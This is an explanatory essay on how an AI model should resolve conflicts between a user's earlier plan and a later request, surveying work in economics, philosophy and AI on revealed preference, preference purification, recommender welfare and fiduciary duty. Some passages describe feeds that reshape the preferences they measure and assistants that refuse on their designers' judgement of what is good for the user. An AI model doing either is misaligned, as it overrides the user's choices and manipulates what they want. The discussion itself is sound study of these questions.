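If a user makes a plan on Sunday and asks for something that conflicts with it on Thursday night, an assistant that has stored the plan and the reason for it must still decide which should take priority. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how it should do this. Some, whose standard example is a smoker, argue that the problem would remain even if the assistant knew everything the user had ever done.

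### The smoker who wants to quit

Bob has smoked for years and says he wants to stop, but he would keep smoking even if a treatment that worked for everybody became available. According to one argument about inverse reinforcement learning, unlimited data on Bob's choices would not show whether he values smoking. The theory that he values it correctly predicts what he does now and what he would do in a wide range of other situations, so an algorithm that judges theories by their predictions has no basis for preferring the rival theory, that he smokes only because he is addicted. People choose between the two theories by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption. According to the same argument, an assistant working for Bob should at least not offer him cigarettes at random moments.

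One reply is that Bob does prefer to smoke but believes that he prefers not to. The case looks puzzling only if one expects his preferences to match his beliefs about them.

Prediction alone can't settle the matter, as the argument claims and as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards also implies. But the argument gives two possible reasons for Bob's refusal of the treatment. He may be in denial about his health, or he may think he will relapse whatever he does. Both beliefs could be false, so someone could correct them and offer the treatment again. If Bob then accepted, his earlier refusal would be poor evidence that he valued smoking. If he still refused, understood the risks and no longer wished to stop, there would be little reason to deny that he valued it. Data of this kind would narrow the question considerably, but would leave open the case in which Bob has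 no false beliefs, keeps smoking and keeps wishing that he didn't.

The reply doesn't deal well with that case. Someone who thinks they dislike jazz may change their mind when they see how often they play it, but Bob already knows how much he smokes and still wants to quit. If his wish were only a mistaken belief about his own preferences, his smoking record should have weakened it. The reply does show that "prefer" can mean two things, what Bob is disposed to choose and what he judges to be better. He can choose one thing and judge another better without contradiction, but an assistant still has to decide which to follow.

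### For and against the considered preference

Those who favour Bob's considered judgement can point out that he endorses it. When he thinks about his urge to smoke, he wishes it had less influence on him, but he doesn't wish the same about his desire to quit. He may also regret smoking afterwards. People usually put more effort into decisions that matter to them, by taking advice or trying out the options, which suggests they expect a considered choice to serve them better than a quick one.

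Choices made in advance have the further advantage that the temptation is absent, but they can still conflict with each other. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. A rule of following choices made in advance would therefore not settle whether to deliver a healthy or an unhealthy snack.

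Regret also depends on when one asks. Someone who stayed up late at a friend's wedding may regret it the next morning and be glad of it a year later.

A plan can also be aspirational, as some requests for documentaries may be. It can also come from other people, as when a user resolves to go to bed early because their partner disapproves of television. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want, including their attitudes to work, care and obedience. A person could hold a preference shaped in this way calmly for years and endorse it whenever asked.

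Finally, the plan would prevent real enjoyment. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right, but the child isn't making a mistake in wanting the chocolate, because it gives the pleasure the child expects. The late-night viewer may likewise be enjoying the programme as much as they expected to.

These objections give an assistant reason to find out where a plan came from and whether the user still holds it before treating it as the user's real preference, but they don't show that the impulse should take priority over the plan.

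### Ranking only what choices agree on

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge what is better for a person without deciding which of their choices reflect their true preferences. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice, features that may affect what a person picks but shouldn't affect how an outside planner evaluates the options. The time of choosing is one example, and the order of items on a menu could be another. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of these conditions.

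A person asked a month ahead may prefer 110 dollars on day 31 to 100 dollars on day 30, but take the 100 when day 30 arrives. Each option is chosen once, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks neither above the other. By their account, those who favour the earlier choice would say it is free of the psychological processes that cause lapses of self-control. Those who favour the later choice would say that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

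The criterion can sometimes rank the two options. If the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, as before, but the second payment can vary, then on day 30 they would wait only for more than 200 dollars, while a month ahead they would wait for anything above about 103 dollars. The criterion therefore ranks waiting above taking the 100 dollars if the second payment is above 200 dollars, ranks it below if the second payment is less than about 103 dollars, and gives no ranking in between. This unranked range widens as present bias gets stronger.

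Bernheim and Rangel reject removing the conflict by treating "100 dollars chosen in advance" and "100 dollars chosen on the day" as different goods, because the person's choices would then be useless to anyone deciding on their behalf. An assistant can't give its user "an episode that I chose myself on Thursday", for example, because the assistant would be the one choosing.

The criterion also never ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. If a person never chose b when a was available, never chose c when b was available, and never chose a when c was available, they could not choose anything when offered all three, yet people do choose something. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

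That guarantee also limits what an analyst can conclude about a feed. Anything a person chooses from a set of options, under any condition that counts, is among the best in that set. If late-night choices count, the analyst can't use the criterion to conclude that the viewer would have been better off asleep. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to exclude some choices, such as those a person made when confused or manipulated. If the analyst excludes either the midnight choice or the Sunday plan, the other becomes decisive. The analyst needs some reason for the exclusion other than the choices themselves, and Bernheim and Rangel want the analyst to state that reason openly.

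### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification". It underlies the best-known argument for nudges, which change how options appear without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein argue that it should be what would make customers better off "as judged by themselves". Similarly, a feed has to show some post first.

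To follow this advice, the director has to know what customers would judge best if they had full attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They say economists take this agent's rationality for granted and never explain how it reasons or where its preferences come from.

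Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary customer. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. They ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would also depend on the cake's position. He might know that the display affects him, but he couldn't work out from this whether he wants the cake too much when it is at the front or too little when it is at the back.

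Another example is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who owned a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for the wording of the question to matter so much, but that doesn't show which price is wrong.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, the customer has made a mistake, because price ranks the two options objectively. A viewer who thinks an hour-long episode lasts twenty minutes has also made a mistake. But there is no such objective ranking between an hour of television and an hour of sleep.

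Time inconsistency may be no easier to purify than the effect of a display. Someone with perfect self-control would carry out their plan, but the snack experiment suggests that the plan itself can depend on when they make it. A worker with perfect self-control would stick to the apple if they decided after lunch, but to the Mars bar if they decided in the late afternoon.

This criticism also applies to algorithms that infer goals by modelling a bias, since they treat the inferred utilities as what the person wants. Those utilities may predict the person's choices well, but that isn't evidence that they should take priority over the rest of the person's psychology.

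One reply in defence of purification comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who regards a preference as a judgement that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. Such a judgement can be wrong. Hausman thinks preferences are usually good evidence about well-being, though well-being does not consist of satisfying them. Short-sightedness and addiction are reasons to distrust that evidence. He can say this without assuming an inner agent, just as one can distrust a faulty thermometer without assuming there is a perfect one inside it, but he then needs some other evidence about well-being. Infante and colleagues warn that people's reports of their own happiness also depend on context, because people give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a response to Hausman, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach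 they criticise.

Another defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, one could purify a preference by asking which of two conflicting preferences fits better with the person's other attitudes, without uncovering the output of a hidden reasoner. If the viewer wants to be alert at work, is proud of early starts and regrets most late nights, the plan to sleep fits better. If they took the job reluctantly and look forward to their programme all day, watching the episode may fit better.

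This gives an assistant something to investigate, and doesn't always favour the plan. But it works only if the other attitudes stay fairly stable. If years of late viewing have also changed the viewer's friendships, ambitions and idea of a good evening, the attitudes meant to settle the conflict are partly a product of the feed.

### Opportunities instead of purified preferences

Respecting people's choices is attractive because an economist needn't claim to know what is good for them. Thoma (2020), discussing a book by Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, asks how welfare economics can keep this anti-paternalist ideal when people choose inconsistently. Sugden's answer is to give people opportunities instead of trying to satisfy their preferences. He thinks it is in people's interest to be able to get whatever they might want to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent.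 Collins explains in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A contractarian looks for arrangements that people could each accept as being in their own interest, and does not advise a planner on how to maximise their welfare.

One advantage of this approach is that the designer of an assistant doesn't need a theory of which self is the real one. A user who asks on Sunday for early nights and on Thursday for an episode has used two opportunities, and neither choice has to be a mistake.

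Sugden's approach is harder to apply when a person wants fewer opportunities. Participants in the phone experiment gave up an average of $4.20 to keep limits on their own use. Being able to buy a limit is itself an opportunity, so the approach seems to favour offering one. But once the limit takes effect, it removes an opportunity that the user may by then want back. Whether the limit gives the user more or less opportunity depends on whether one counts when the user chooses it or when it takes effect.

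The approach also offers little guidance on ranking. Even when a feed makes millions of posts available, the first ten can determine most of what people see. Someone who valued opportunity would probably want users to be able to choose between ranking systems or switch ranking off, but this would leave the default order undecided.

### Recommenders without a theory of welfare

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems has not dealt with these questions. The usual justification for such systems is that they estimate people's preferences and use them to recommend good items. This assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer, which is a claim about welfare. Khosrowi and Beck say that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and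 philosophy have since undermined.

The way researchers evaluate recommenders supports this criticism. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, the dominant measures, such as click-through rates, treat behaviour as the truth about whether users are satisfied. A system can therefore score perfectly by predicting every click of someone who wishes they clicked less. The criticism applies less to some research, such as that of Kleinberg and colleagues, who say explicitly that they count only System 2's utility, though they don't defend this choice against the objections that Sugden or Bernheim and Rangel would raise.

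### Systems that change the preferences they measure

Economists usually discuss a planner who observes a person's conflicting choices from outside. Kanwal and Tran argue that an AI system can't be an outside observer, because it helps form the preferences it measures. A feed affects what people come to enjoy, and even a question can affect what they want, as Popowski and colleagues' interviews may have done.

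Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. In their model, preferences are part of the state of the world and can change after each action the system takes. They point out that existing methods favour preferences from particular moments, often implicitly. Recommenders favour immediate engagement, for example, and training on human feedback favours people's judgements after an interaction.

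They propose that a system should improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's layers of preference.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end of the period, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** The system should not move preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
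- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not make people's factual errors worse.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less the system knows about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

If reflective endorsement were the only requirement, a feed could meet it by gradually turning the viewer into someone who no longer minds being tired and who would approve of the result. Bounded influence guards against this. Suppose one could measure the viewer's taste for late nights on a scale from 0 to 1, and the feed raised it by a further 0.02 each week relative to the baseline. The constraint limits the sum of the weekly gaps, which are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. The sum is 0.42 after six weeks and 0.56 after seven, so a feed with a budget of 0.5 would exceed it in the seventh week. A separate limit caps the gap at any one time.

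The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is no intervention and the viewer already has a compulsive habit, an assistant that helped them break it would use up the budget just as a harmful feed would. Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for cases such as addiction, where protecting someone's agency may require changing what they want. They also leave open how to measure each layer and how much conflict or influence to allow. Designers who use their framework have to make these judgements themselves and state them.

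A stricter rule would avoid some of these judgements. Kanwal and Tran describe a proposal by Carroll and colleagues under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person might come to have. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and has a similar weakness, since inaction always passes the test and often little else would.

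### Preferences about preferences

Another approach is to let people say which of their own impulses count as biases. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a proposal for AI systems that learn what people want, starts from a person's revealed preferences and subtracts a bias term. Something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one. For example, the system discounts Bob's cravings for cigarettes if he wishes they had no influence on him, but it leaves alone the preference of a neighbour who has an identical smoking record and is happy with it.

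Higher-level preferences take precedence. Someone may want to procrastinate less, which is a preference about their own behaviour, but also value the imagination that comes with an unstructured day. That further preference could partly overrule the first. Similarly, a diner who takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy may accept the general principle that options they don't take shouldn't affect their choice, and still think it right to make an exception here.

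This explains, without appealing to an outsider's idea of health, what is wrong with offering Bob cigarettes. But it automatically gives priority to higher-level preferences, which can be as short-lived, or as much a product of other people's opinions, as any others. A teenager may sincerely wish not to enjoy a kind of music that their friends despise. Another problem, acknowledged in the proposal, is that a system could influence the answers through its choice of questions. The same viewer could answer yes to both "Do you want to stop wasting your evenings?" and "Do you want to give up your favourite way to relax?" One suggested safeguard is to infer preferences from a period that the system can no longer influence, such as the previous year. This would not help if the feed was already in use that year, because it could have influenced the viewer's preferences then.

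### An assistant with a duty of loyalty

Lawyers have long dealt with agents who know more than the people they serve. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards a client. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) work out what such a duty would require of an AI system.

Benthall and Shekman distinguish two interpretations of loyalty. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the client's directions. Under the best-interests model, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it for the client's benefit. They prefer the best-interests model for AI because users can't foresee everything a complex system might do, so users' instructions are always incomplete. Their examples include an email service that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident.

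They also think correcting time inconsistency could be a proper role for a fiduciary adviser. A system might infer a client's rewards by assuming one level of patience, then recommend what a more patient person with the same rewards would do. Skalse and Abate's theorem is a reason for caution, because the inferred rewards may mislead an adviser who discounts differently from the client.

The law sometimes avoids inferring a person's interests. A trustee who invests money must generally follow the prudent investor rule, which defines the client's interests by the standards of modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman imagine a "prudent user rule" for a social media company that owed its users a fiduciary duty. If research had shown its service to be addictive and harmful, a court might find the company negligent for using engagement to measure users' interests. Such a rule would be easier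 to enforce than a duty to satisfy everyone's deepest preferences, but it could ignore what is unusual about a person. Under the investor rule, a trustee needn't sell shares that a client objects to on political grounds. A prudent-user standard for sleep might similarly be wrong for someone who works nights.

### One more episode

Suppose that on Sunday a user asks the assistant on their television to help them stop watching late at night. At half past eleven on Thursday they ask for one more episode. They know how long it lasts and when their alarm will ring. The approaches would lead to different responses:

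| Approach | Response on Thursday | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Play the episode | The user choosing something else |
| Priority for the long-run preference | Decline | Signs that the plan was aspirational, imposed or out of date |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Either, because the choices conflict | A good reason to disregard one of the choices |
| Sugden's opportunity view | Play the episode, and offer a lock to anyone who wants one | A lock the user had already chosen, though its authority is debatable |
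| Kanwal and Tran | Remind the user of the plan and leave the choice open, without encouraging a stronger habit | The baseline and the limits the designer sets |
| *Learning (meta-)preferences* | Decline if the user regards the late-night urge as a bias | A higher preference, such as wanting to be spontaneous sometimes |
| Fiduciary duty, obedience model | Follow instructions, with some rule for when they conflict | Whether the Sunday request covered later changes of mind |
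| Fiduciary duty, best-interests model | Advise against it, and perhaps decline | What a prudent user in this person's situation would want |

Khosrowi and Beck's argument implies that a developer should not call either response good for the user without saying which preferences matter to welfare, and why. It doesn't favour one response over the other. The criticism of the inner rational agent bears on how the assistant explains a refusal. If the assistant says "You don't really want this", it is making a claim about a hidden preference, which the user is entitled to doubt. It could instead cite the user's earlier request, as in "You asked me on Sunday to say no tonight", which the user can check.

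That difference also matters for paternalism. An assistant that declines to play another episode because its designers think people should sleep more is imposing their judgement, whereas one that declines because the user asked it to is following an instruction, although the user may now resent it. Making the coaching role optional, as Anderson and colleagues propose, helps distinguish these cases. But playing the next episode automatically also influences the user, so a designer can't avoid the issue by building an assistant that never refuses.

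To learn which request should prevail on Thursday, one could ask the user at several different times, including late in the evening with an episode waiting. This would be more informative than asking only on Sunday, which gives Sunday's judgement the authority that is in dispute. Some users might say even late in the evening that they want the assistant to hold them to the plan. Their choices about this rule would then be consistent, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion could rank having the rule above not having it, even though their choices about the episode would still conflict.
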